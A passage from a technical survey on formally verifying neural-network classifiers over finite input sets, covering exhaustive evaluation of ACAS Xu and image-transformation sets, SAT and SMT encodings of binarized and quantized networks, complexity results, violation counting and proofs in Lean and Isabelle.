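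The difference comes from the angle to the intruder, which φ9 allows to run from −0.4 to −0.14 radians. The grid spacing is 2π/40, or about 0.157, so the nearby grid values are −0.471, −0.314 and −0.157. Allowed angles below about −0.393 are closer to −0.471 than to −0.314, so they round to −0.471, which is outside the allowed range.

The 60 points come from 5 distances, 2 angles, 1 heading, 2 own speeds and 3 intruder speeds. Including the third angle gives 5 × 3 × 1 × 2 × 3 = 90 points, so at least 30 are missing. More may be missing because φ9 allows intruder speeds down to 0, and the paper's formula for evenly spaced inputs rounds 0 to 0, which isn't one of the four speeds on the grid. Unless the code raises such speeds to 50, the network can receive inputs that are not among the 860,672.

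The heading has the opposite problem. Its allowed range starts at −3.141592, but the grid value is −π, or −3.1415927, which is just outside. Taken literally, the constraint contains no grid points. A program that selected points this way would check nothing and report that the property holds, since a statement about every member of an empty set is true. Recording the size of the set guards against this.

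The required class is also uncertain. Jia and Rinard first describe φ9 as requiring "strong left" even though the previous advisory was "weak right", but they later write that verifying it means checking for "weak right" at all 60 points. "Strong left" is more plausible, because the point of the description is that the advisory should change. They report how long the check took but not whether the property held, so their results don't show which class they tested.

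None of this is a flaw in exhaustive evaluation. The pass over all 860,672 points already includes the 30 missing ones, and choosing them correctly would take almost no extra time. But more computation cannot reveal that S or c is wrong.

### Comparing networks with the original tables

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 original networks with the original tables, state by state. There are five tables, one for each previous advisory, and each covers 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840 states. The networks agreed with the tables on 92% to 99% of states where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of states where it called for a turn.

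An average over the whole table would hide this weakness, because "clear of conflict" covers most of the states. But the figures for turns may overstate the networks' errors. Each network was trained for a single value of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, but each table covers ten values. Boniol and colleagues describe a comparison over all the states, and if they included the other nine values, some of the disagreement comes from using a network outside its part of the table.

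They also checked the ten properties from *Reluplex* on the tables themselves. Four of the ten fail for at least one table, but φ9 holds for all five. A network that copied the tables perfectly would therefore violate some of the properties that researchers use to test such networks.

Boniol and colleagues propose replacing the networks with binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no tests on the bits of the input. These graphs store repeated parts only once. They shrink each table from 944 megabytes to less than 3 and keep every advisory. The resulting program has about 1.5 million lines of code. Boniol and colleagues ran it on every entry in the five tables, about 449 million checks in total, to confirm that it gives the right advisory.

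### Correct advisories and mid-air collisions

A property such as φ9 concerns a single advisory. In flight, the network issues a new advisory every second, and each one changes the position from which the next is computed. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) tests whether the original networks avoid collisions over a whole encounter.

They made the problem finite by rounding the state of the two aircraft: their relative position, their speeds and the heading of the aircraft that follows the advisories. They then worked backwards from collisions, which they defined as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet at the same altitude. In outline, the search has four steps:

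1. Take a small group of collision states and assume which advisory the aircraft was following.
2. Calculate exactly where both aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the network on every rounded state in that earlier region, and keep only the states where it gives the assumed advisory.
4. Repeat from the remaining states until none are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range.

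If no states are left, that group of collisions cannot happen in the rounded system. If the search gets out of range, it has found a complete path from a normal starting position to a collision.

Rounding positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5° left 1,267,200 groups to search. The program usually found a collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the collisions with the original networks and no rounding, the aircraft still collided. The collisions occurred even with perfect sensors, advisories followed at once and an intruder flying straight at constant speed.

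In one of these encounters, the network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. A check of that advisory alone would find nothing wrong. In another, the aircraft is already moving clear of an intruder behind it when the network turns it back into the intruder's path. In a third, the angle to the intruder passes from −π to π, which are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. The advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, and Bak and Tran suspect that the jump in the input caused the switch.

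They did prove safety for a restricted case in which the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This took 3.7 million groups and about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof applies to the rounded system and checks for collisions only once per second. They found another collision using the original networks at 964.1 feet per second, just below that range.

Random simulation would have missed most of what the backward search found. For aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions on average, all with the network-controlled aircraft flying below 453 feet per second. The backward search found a collision at 881.6 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the same number of simulations produced an average of 0.07 collisions.

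### Every distinct rotation of a photograph

Rounding can also make a set finite without any change to the classifier. A digital image can be rotated by infinitely many angles, but it has finitely many pixels, so many angles give exactly the same result. Pei and colleagues built VeriVis, which finds the angles at which the image changes and runs the classifier once for each distinct image.

Suppose that each pixel of a rotated 3 × 3 image copies the nearest pixel of the original. As the angle grows from 0° to 90°, the corner pixels switch to a new source at about 24.3° and 65.7°, and the pixels in the middle of each side switch at 30° and 60°. The image stays the same between these angles, so the quarter turn produces only five different images.

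For rotations of up to 2° in either direction, an image of 224 × 224 pixels has at most 95,496 distinct versions, and one of 299 × 299 has at most 225,552. (The paper's introduction gives 95,496 for the larger size, but its detailed results give it for the smaller, which fits how the counts grow with image size.) Changing the brightness of every pixel by the same amount, up to 100 grey levels in either direction, gives only 200 altered images.

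What VeriVis proves is label preservation, not that the class is correct. Pei and colleagues ran four of these checks for MobileNet, a compact image classifier, on 100,000 test photographs:

| Change | Altered images per photograph | Photographs that always keep their class |
|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | 4 | 28.5% |
| Erosion (spreads dark areas) | 4 | 34.6% |
| Dilation (spreads bright areas) | 4 | 31.0% |
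| Reflection | 3 | 32.8% |

A complete proof for reflection takes four runs of the network, one on the original photograph and one on each of its three mirror images. About two thirds of the photographs fail, which is less concerning because two of the three reflections turn the picture upside down.

Enumeration also found errors that a search guided by the network's gradients missed. For changes in brightness, VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations as that search did.

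Because VeriVis needs only a classifier's outputs, Pei and colleagues could apply it to commercial image-recognition services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. They measured 0.9 seconds per query to Google's service, and each query cost $0.001. Checking all the small rotations of one photograph would have taken a day and cost about $95, so they checked only changes that produce few distinct images.

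A proof of this kind depends on how the software rotates an image. A program that blends neighbouring pixels produces a different set of images, and so does physically tilting the camera.

### Small networks in 2026

Exhaustive evaluation suits small networks with a few discrete inputs, and recent work has produced many of these. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) studied networks whose weights a language model wrote directly from a description of the task, without training. One network performs five operations on pairs of 8-bit numbers. Running it on all 5 × 256 × 256 = 327,680 possible inputs took 4.5 seconds and found no errors.

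Another network gives the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399. The language model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5, and running the network on all 292,194 dates showed that every answer was off by a day. With the constant corrected, every answer was right.

That mistake would have shown up in any test, but others are harder to catch. Bhattacharjee and colleagues altered single weights in their networks and tried to detect the resulting errors with 20,000 random inputs. The random tests missed 42 of the 567 alterations that caused an error somewhere in the set.

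They also give a condition under which one exhaustive run counts as a proof on other machines. The usual 32-bit number format can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 exactly. If a layer's inputs, weights and biases are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms each neuron adds total at most 2²⁴, then no partial sum needs rounding, so the order of the additions cannot affect the result. Fractions such as 3/4 also qualify, after multiplication by a suitable power of 2. In the day-of-week network, the largest such total is about 1.3 million. The guarantee is lost if the hardware switches to 16-bit numbers or uses certain shortcuts for convolutions. Most networks in use won't meet the condition, because trained weights rarely have such simple values.

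Some sets are too large to run in full but contain many inputs that the network treats identically. A routing network in the same study maps a 32-bit internet address to a destination for the data. Its weights use only 20 of the 32 bits, and so do the routing rules. Running the 2²⁰ patterns of those bits, which took 23 seconds, therefore covers all 4.3 billion addresses. A network that checks the final digit of card numbers has 10¹⁶ possible inputs. Each digit adds a fixed amount to the hidden neurons, and a program that tracked these running totals found only 145 different states to check and finished in 0.1 seconds.

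Exhaustive evaluation can also be applied to the parts of a network. *PixLUT* (2026) turns image classifiers into circuits on reprogrammable chips. Each node in such a network reads k values of b bits each, so it has only 2^(kb) possible inputs, or 64 if k is 3 and b is 2. After training, the method records each node's output for every possible input in a table, which the chip stores. Because each table matches its node on every input, the circuit gives the same class as the trained network on every image. Anything proved about which class the trained network outputs therefore also holds for the chip, but the match does not show that the class is correct.

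### Where the method stops

Jia and Rinard's large network took almost exactly a microsecond per input on one processor core. The estimates in the table are based on that speed, but the measured times come from different networks and machines, which is why 95,496 photographs took far longer than 860,672 grid points.

A million processor cores would cut the time to run all 16-digit strings from 317 years to under three hours, and all pairs of 32-bit numbers from 585,000 years to about seven months. With larger networks, running every input becomes impractical at much smaller input sets. At 5.9 milliseconds per image, VGG-19 would need 293 days for 4.3 billion inputs. For small transformers, the type of network used in language models, a complete run is still practical if the sequences are short. A vocabulary of 64 tokens gives 16.8 million sequences of four tokens. Each additional token multiplies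 that number by 64, and each additional 8-bit pixel multiplies the number of possible images by 256.

| Set | Number of inputs | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals up to 3,999 | 3,999 | 0.2 s | Bhattacharjee and colleagues |
| Rotations of one photograph by up to 2° | up to 95,496 | 12 minutes | Pei and colleagues, VGG-19 |
| Slight shears of one photograph | up to 250,000 | 31 minutes | Pei and colleagues, VGG-19 |
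| Dates from 1600 to 2399 | 292,194 | 8 s | Bhattacharjee and colleagues |
| Five operations on pairs of 8-bit numbers | 327,680 | 4.5 s | Bhattacharjee and colleagues |
| Jia and Rinard's collision-avoidance grid | 860,672 | 0.9 s | Jia and Rinard, large network |
| One original ACAS Xu table | 89,799,840 | 90 s | estimate |
| All 32-bit internet addresses, one by one | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 72 minutes | estimate |
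| All 16-digit strings, one by one | 10¹⁶ | 317 years | estimate |
| All pairs of 32-bit numbers | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585,000 years | estimate |
| All 8-bit greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels | 256⁷⁸⁴ | a number of years with 1,875 digits | estimate |

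## Evidence from solvers when the set is too large to list

An engineer who can't run every input can describe the set by a rule and have a solver search it for a counterexample. A solver is a program that takes constraints on unknown values and either finds values that meet them all or proves that none exist. It can rule out huge numbers of inputs in one step, so its running time doesn't have to grow in proportion to the size of the set.

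### Writing the query

The query is the opposite of the property. If class c does not always win, then some input gives another class a score at least as high:

for some x in S, f_j(x) ≥ f_c(x) for at least one class j other than c

With ten classes, this is nine inequalities joined by "or", and the solver looks for an x that makes at least one of them true. Any such x is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds. With ≥, every tie counts as a failure. Under the lowest-index rule, ≥ becomes > for each class j larger than c.

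Many neural-network verifiers read queries in a format called VNN-LIB, which names the inputs X_0, X_1 and so on, and the outputs Y_0, Y_1 and so on. If a network has three classes and should output the middle one, the output part of the query is:

```
(assert (or (and (>= Y_0 Y_1))
            (and (>= Y_2 Y_1))))
```

The rest of the query defines S. Verifiers built for robustness usually take a range for each input, such as 0 ≤ X_0 ≤ 1. If X_0 must be exactly 0 or 1, the query needs another "or" for that input. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) gives the format a formal grammar and meaning, including a version in which all numbers are exact reals. It also lets a query cover several networks or refer to hidden layers.

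Writing such queries by hand for thousands of images would be tedious. *Vehicle* (2024) presents a language in which the user declares a network, a dataset and a property, and a program generates the queries. In slightly simplified notation, this specification requires class 7 for each of 500 images:

```
@network
score : Tensor Real [784] -> Tensor Real [10]

@dataset
images : Tensor Real [500, 784]

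@property
allSevens = forall i . forall j . j != 7 =>
  score (images ! i) ! 7 > score (images ! i) ! j
```

Here i runs over the images and j over the classes. Both have finitely many values, so the property amounts to 500 × 9 = 4,500 comparisons. For a plain list of images, running the network would be simpler. The notation is more useful when each image comes with a set of altered versions too large to list. A further "forall x" then covers every altered version x of image i, and x becomes the solver's unknown. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt et al., 2024) describes the translation.

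*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) compares Vehicle with CAISAR, a platform whose language derives from WhyML, a language for specifying and verifying programs. A CAISAR specification loads the images with `read_dataset` and applies a condition such as `robust` to the whole dataset. In both languages, the user must state which network and data the property is about.

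### A binarized neuron as a counting constraint

Binarized networks, in which each weight and each neuron's output has only two possible values, have the most direct exact encoding. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) translates such networks into formulas for a SAT solver, which decides whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true.

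Take a neuron with three inputs u₁, u₂ and u₃, each −1 or 1. Its weights are 1, −1 and 1, and its bias is 0, so it outputs 1 if u₁ − u₂ + u₃ ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. The translation has three steps:

1. Replace each input by a bit that is 0 or 1, using u = 2x − 1. The sum becomes 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 1.
2. Remove the negative weight by writing ¬x₂ ("not x₂") for 1 − x₂. The sum becomes 2(x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃) − 3.
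3. Solve for the count. The sum is at least 0 when x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.5. A count is a whole number, so this means at least 2.

If x₄ is the output bit, the neuron is now the counting constraint that x₄ is true exactly when at least two of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true.

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | u₁ − u₂ + u₃ | Count | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
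| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Rounding the threshold from 1.5 up to 2 does not change the result. A bias of −0.4 would move the threshold to 1.7, which also rounds up to 2. Binarized networks usually rescale each sum with real-valued constants (batch normalization), but this only moves the threshold or, if the scale factor is negative, reverses the inequality. The encoding is therefore exact even though some constants are not whole numbers.

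SAT solvers normally take formulas made of clauses that must all hold, where each clause joins bits or negated bits with "or". Six clauses are enough for this neuron. One of them is (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₄), which makes x₄ true whenever x₁ is true and x₂ is false. Listing input combinations this way is infeasible for a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, because there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 inputs.

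Narodytska and colleagues instead add bits that keep a running count. Let r(i, j) be true when at least j of the first i terms are true. Then r(i, j) is true if r(i−1, j) already was, or if term i is true and r(i−1, j−1) was. In the example, r(2, 1) is x₁ ∨ ¬x₂, r(2, 2) is x₁ ∧ ¬x₂, and the output is

x₄ = r(3, 2) = (x₃ ∧ r(2, 1)) ∨ r(2, 2)

For 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, this takes at most 5,000 extra bits.

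Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, use the same neuron to show how a solver reasons. In their example, the inputs have to obey three rules: if x₂ is 1 then x₁ is 1, if x₁ is 1 then x₃ is 1, and the number of 1s is odd. Let S be the set of inputs that obey them, and let the required output be 1. The query asks for a member of S with x₄ = 0, and the solver proceeds as follows:

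1. With x₄ = 0, at most one of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ can be true.
2. Try x₃ = 1. The other two must then be false, so x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, which breaks the first rule. Therefore x₃ = 0.
3. By the second rule x₁ = 0, and by the first x₂ = 0. The input now has no 1s, which breaks the third rule.

There is no counterexample, so the property holds. S contains only (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and both give 1 in the table.

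For three inputs, listing every case in a table is quicker than a proof. But if a neuron has 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, its output is 1 once 50 terms are true, whatever the other 50 are, so the solver covers 2⁵⁰ combinations in one step. When a trial fails, the solver also adds a clause that rules out the combination that caused the failure, so it never tries that combination again.

The argmax rule can also be encoded with counting constraints. Each class score is a weighted sum of bits, and Narodytska and colleagues compare two classes by subtracting one sum from the other. Bits with the same weight in both sums cancel, and the remaining bits form the constraint. The query contains one such constraint for each rival class and requires at least one to hold.

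Even with running counts, the formulas get large. Yang and colleagues note that a few hundred neurons can produce millions of clauses. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), also by Jia and Rinard, introduced a solver that works on the counting constraints without turning them into clauses. Yang and colleagues built another solver of this kind, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, and tested it on a benchmark of 960 tasks. Each task is to determine whether a network's output can change when at most a given number of input bits flip, so the set of inputs is finite. Of these tasks, 835 have a counterexample. The table shows how three solvers did on the other 125, with a limit of 500 seconds per task. The score is the average time, counting each unsolved task as 1,000 seconds.

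| Solver | Form of each neuron | Proved, out of 125 | Score (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | clauses | 77 | 478 |
| RoundingSat | linear inequalities over bits | 123 | 72 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | counting constraint | 125 | 16 |

A separate proof checker confirmed 124 of CryptoMiniSat-BNN's 125 answers.

### Quantized networks

Quantized networks, which typically store each number in 4 to 8 bits, are more common than binarized ones. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) describes a neuron that computes a weighted sum of whole numbers, divides it by a power of 2, rounds down, and limits the result to between 0 and a maximum. With inputs 10 and 4, weights 3 and −2 and a bias of 5, the sum is 27. Dividing by 4 gives 6.75, which rounds down to 6.

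A bit-exact encoding includes the rounding and the cut-offs. It uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which extends SAT solving to numbers and other kinds of data. The encoding represents each number as a bit-vector, a fixed-length string of bits that follows the usual rules of computer arithmetic.

Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, show why the rounding matters. Their example network computes

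f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

and its output must be at least 2.7. For the input (0.749, 0.498), exact arithmetic gives 2.745. With six bits after the binary point, rounding down turns the inputs into 47/64 and 31/64, and the output falls to 2.6875. (The paper prints 2.6867.) The property holds for the exact network and fails for the quantized one. Sena and colleagues avoid the mismatch by checking the program code that implements the network. They verified networks with hundreds of neurons in under an hour.

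Henzinger and colleagues made the SMT approach much faster by simplifying the formula before solving it. For example, if interval bounds show that a neuron's sum is never positive, the neuron always outputs 0 and the solver can ignore it. They tested a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters on MNIST digits, letting every pixel change by up to a given number of steps. A task counts as solved if the solver finds a proof or a counterexample.

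| Largest change per pixel | Images per set, up to | Solved, earlier encoding | Solved, new encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3⁷⁸⁴ | 92 of 99 | 99 of 99 |
| 2 steps | 5⁷⁸⁴ | 20 of 99 | 94 of 99 |
| 3 steps | 7⁷⁸⁴ | 2 of 96 | 71 of 96 |
| 4 steps | 9⁷⁸⁴ | 1 of 97 | 54 of 97 |

Even the smallest of these limits, 3⁷⁸⁴, has 375 digits. The median time for solved tasks was 5 seconds, compared with 2,798 seconds for the earlier encoding. Most of the gain came from the interval bounds. Without them, the solver settled 107 tasks instead of 318.

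Integer programming is another exact method. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) reports that QVIP, a 2023 tool, encodes a quantized network's weights and operations as linear constraints on integers.

### Logic gates and decision trees

Some classifiers, such as logic-gate networks, are easier to encode because they do no multiplication. A logic-gate network consists of gates, such as AND or XOR, that each take two bits and return one. Training determines each gate's operation, and a few clauses encode each gate. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) give each class its own block of output bits and score the class by the number of 1s in that block.

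To compare two scores, the formula includes a circuit that sorts each block so that the 1s come first. A score of 3 out of 5 becomes 11100 and a score of 2 becomes 11000. One class beats another if in some position it has a 1 and the other has a 0. Ties go to the class with the highest index, so the formula requires the winning class to match or beat every class with a lower index and beat every class with a higher one.

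Kresse and colleagues proved properties about pairs of inputs, for example that changing a person's recorded ethnicity never changes the class when the network's confidence is above some threshold. Their networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates. Every query took less than 10 seconds on one network with 900 gates and another with 150. Searching for the lowest safe threshold took longer, and for one dataset it exceeded the eight-hour limit on networks with more than 100 gates per layer. An argmax property should be easier to check because it needs only one copy of the network, while these queries need two.

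A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests such as "x is at most 10". An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) presents VoTE, a tool that divides the inputs into boxes within which each tree's output is constant. All the inputs in a box get the same scores, so one check per box is enough.

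Suppose x is a whole number from 0 to 255, one tree asks whether x is at most 10, and another asks whether it is at most 20. The trees have four combinations of answers, but no number is both at most 10 and above 20, so three checks cover all 256 inputs. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found VoTE practical for up to 25 trees of depth up to 20 when there are few input variables. Such an ensemble can have as many as 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations of paths, so VoTE depends on discarding impossible ones early. Verification is harder for high-dimensional inputs such as images.

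A box can also contain no whole numbers, as it would if the thresholds were 10.2 and 10.7. A tool that treats x as a real number could report an error in that box, although no member of S lies there.

### Enclosing the set in a continuous region

Verifiers for continuous regions can also prove properties of finite sets. The engineer chooses a region that contains every member of S and proves that the classifier outputs c throughout it. This is sound, but the proof can fail because of points outside S.

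Suppose S contains only x = 0 and x = 1, and the required class's score exceeds the only other class's score by |x − 1/2| − 1/4. The difference is 1/4 at both inputs, so the property holds on S. At x = 1/2 the difference is −1/4, so no sound verifier can prove the property for the whole interval from 0 to 1. A complete verifier would return a counterexample such as x = 1/2, but a counterexample disproves the property for S only if it is a member of S.

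Text classifiers often need this approach. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, point out that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Chen and colleagues draw a box around each embedding and search for the largest box size at which a verifier can still prove that the class stays the same. If these boxes contain the embeddings of all the substitutes for each word, no combination of substitutions changes the class.

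Chen and colleagues applied this method to classifiers that predict from a short description whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The substitutes were gender-related words, which training had pulled so close together that a box extending 0.0003 in each direction was enough to contain them. The method certified 90% of 50 sentences for a model with eight transformer blocks, but only 12% for a model with ten blocks and the same accuracy (88%). They can't tell whether the larger model is less fair or just harder to verify. Running the model on every version of each sentence might settle this, since a sentence in which one word has 50 substitutes has only 51 versions.

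Fixed-feature explanations raise the same issue. Such an explanation is a set of input features whose values guarantee the class, whatever allowed values the other features take. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small network assigns the input (0, 1, 1) to class 2. The last two features stay fixed at 1 while the first varies from 0 to 1. Interval bounds put the score of class 1 between 15 and 22 and that of class 2 between 46 and 55, so the network always outputs class 2. If the first feature can only be 0 or 1, S has two members and the proof covers both.

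A basic procedure for shortening an explanation starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. A feature stays free if the verifier can still prove that the classifier outputs the same class. This takes one verifier query per feature, or 784 for an MNIST image.

An example in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* shows how such a proof can fail even though every real input passes. The classifier adds two parts, both of which depend on a bit x₂, and gives the required class when the total is at least 0:

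| x₂ | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

Both values of x₂ give the required class. A method that bounds the parts separately can't prove this, because each part can be as low as −2, which makes the lower bound on the total −4. A total of −4 would require x₂ to be 0 in one part and 1 in the other.

### How hard the problem is

Running the classifier on every input takes time proportional to the size of the set, which is 2ⁿ if n free bits describe it. A solver is often much faster, but exact verification is NP-hard.

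The reason is that the problem contains 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of bits satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. Any such list can be turned into a small classifier:

1. Give the network one input bit for each variable.
2. For each clause, add a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − t), where t is the number of true terms in the clause. For the clause (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃), this is ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which is 1 for the input (0, 1, 0) and 0 for the other seven. The neuron outputs 1 when its clause is false and 0 otherwise.
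3. Let the score of class 1 be the sum of these neurons, which is the number of false clauses. Let the score of class 2 always be 1/2.

The network outputs class 2 exactly when every clause is true. It therefore outputs class 1 for all 2ⁿ inputs exactly when no assignment satisfies the clauses, so any fast method for proving argmax properties would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, and proving that there is none is coNP-complete. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) reviews a similar construction for real-valued inputs, which needs extra neurons to force each input to be 0 or 1. Binarized networks are no easier to verify in the worst case, as *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) shows with a construction that also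 uses one neuron per clause. Having only one input does not make the problem easier either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes a whole assignment as a single number, whose base-4 digits are each 1 or 3, and builds a narrow network that reads them.

The same idea is useful for testing verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark in which Edoardo Manino turned 100 random formulas with 2 to 100 variables into ReLU networks. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. The correct answers are known in advance, so a wrong verdict exposes a bug in the verifier.

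Henzinger and colleagues proved a stronger result for quantized networks. If the specification can use bit-vector operations on the outputs, verification is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Their proof starts from formulas that alternate "for every" and "there exists". With k "for every" variables, each other variable may need a value for each of 2ᵏ cases. The proof stores all these cases in one number 2ᵏ bits long.

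The PSPACE result of Henzinger and colleagues holds because the number of bits is part of the problem and is written in binary. A width of 2¹⁰⁰ bits takes only 101 binary digits to write, but no computer could store a number with that many bits. Henzinger and colleagues took their result as part of the reason quantized networks are harder to verify in practice. Alsmann and colleagues disagree that quantization is the cause. They show that for a network whose weights are already stored at a given width, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, even with bit-vector specifications. It is also NP-complete with linear specifications when the width is part of the problem. Argmax comparisons are linear, so the PSPACE result does not make them harder to verify for an ordinary 8-bit network.

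All these results concern the worst case. With one-step changes, the method of Henzinger and colleagues settled every MNIST task and 76 of 87 tasks on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. It did so even though the sets were far too large to list.

### Counting the violations

A counterexample shows that the property fails, but not how many inputs in S the classifier gets wrong. Exhaustive evaluation gives that number without extra work. When S is described rather than listed, counting the errors is at least as hard as proving the property, because a count of zero proves it.

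In the construction from 3-SAT, the satisfying assignments correspond one-to-one with the inputs that get the wrong class. Counting these violations therefore counts the formula's solutions, which is #P-complete and thought to be much harder than finding one. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) uses a correspondence of this kind to prove that counting violations is #P-complete. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) shows that counting them is #P-hard for binarized networks.

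Approximate counting is more practical. The ApproxMC algorithm adds random rules to the query, each requiring an odd or an even number of 1s among some randomly chosen bits. Each rule removes about half of the violations. Once few enough are left, the solver lists them all, and the algorithm doubles their number once for each rule. If 37 violations remain after ten rules, the estimate is 37 × 2¹⁰ = 37,888.

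With Yang and colleagues' settings, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. In this example, the true count would probably be between about 21,000 and 68,000. Their version for binarized networks produced certified counts for 86% of the queries within 5,000 seconds each, compared with 4% for a version that turned the neurons into clauses.

Random sampling is simpler than approximate counting and works well when violations are common. But if one input in a billion gets the wrong class, a sample of a million random inputs will contain no violations 99.9% of the time. Approximate counting can still estimate how many there are, because the solver searches for them.

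## Theorems checked in a proof assistant

An engineer who relies on a solver's result has to trust the whole solver, and several tools at VNN-COMP 2025 gave wrong or unsupported answers. A proof assistant reduces the amount of software the engineer has to trust. It is a program, such as Isabelle/HOL, Lean or Coq, that checks every step of the definitions and proofs people write in it. The engineer defines the classifier, the input set and the argmax rule, then states the finite-set property as a theorem about them.

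### The kernel

Only one part of a proof assistant, called the kernel, can create theorems. It contains the basic rules of logic, such as the rule that A together with "A implies B" gives B, and accepts a statement only if it follows from them. Much larger programs around the kernel search for proofs. A bug in one of these programs may make the search fail, but it can't produce a false theorem, because the kernel rejects any step that breaks a rule. Developers keep the kernel small enough for experts to inspect, since a bug there could make it accept a false theorem.

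The two-score layer that illustrated interval bounds, f₁ = 2a − b and f₂ = a − b, makes a complete example in Lean. Multiplying the inputs by 10 turns them into whole numbers without changing which score is larger:

```
def f (a b : Int) : Int × Int := (2 * a - b, a - b)

def S : List (Int × Int) := [(6, 4), (7, 3), (5, 5)]

theorem class1 : ∀ x ∈ S, (f x.1 x.2).1 > (f x.1 x.2).2 := by decide
```

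The first line defines the network, the second lists three inputs, and the third states that the first score is larger on all of them. The command `decide` makes Lean calculate whether the statement is true, and the kernel repeats the calculation before it accepts the theorem. If the last input were (−5, 5), the scores would be −15 and −10, and Lean would reject the proof.

This method also evaluates the classifier on every input, but it does so inside the proof assistant's logic. Unlike the log of an ordinary run, the resulting theorem can be used as a step in a larger proof, for example about a control system that contains the classifier.

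### From a TensorFlow file to a definition

Brucker and Stell, who first published their Isabelle work in 2023, wrote a command that imports networks from TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, so that users don't have to enter the weights by hand. Their motive was certification. At the highest assurance levels, standards such as EN 50128 for railway software require a formal specification, and the usual tools need human-readable program code, which a trained network doesn't have.

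TensorFlow's export consists of two files. One is a text file that describes the layers, and the other is a binary file that holds the weights and biases as 32-bit numbers. As Brucker and Stell describe it, the import works as follows:

1. The command decodes the binary file and inserts the numbers into the description of the layers.
2. It converts the result into a definition in Isabelle, with each number as a fraction.
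3. It proves that the definition is well formed, for example that each layer accepts as many numbers as the previous one produces.

From then on, Isabelle treats the numbers as exact reals, so the theorems are about a network that never rounds. Its weights may still differ slightly from those in the file. In one imported example, the first weight is 3342313/5000000, or 0.6684626. No 32-bit number equals this fraction exactly, because every 32-bit number is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of 2, and the fraction's denominator contains factors of 5. The definition therefore uses a short decimal close to the stored weight, probably within 10⁻⁷ of it.

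To check that the imported network matches the original, Brucker and Stell ran both on test inputs and proved in Isabelle that the outputs agree to within 0.001 in one lemma and 0.000001 in another. These lemmas cover only the inputs in the test file.

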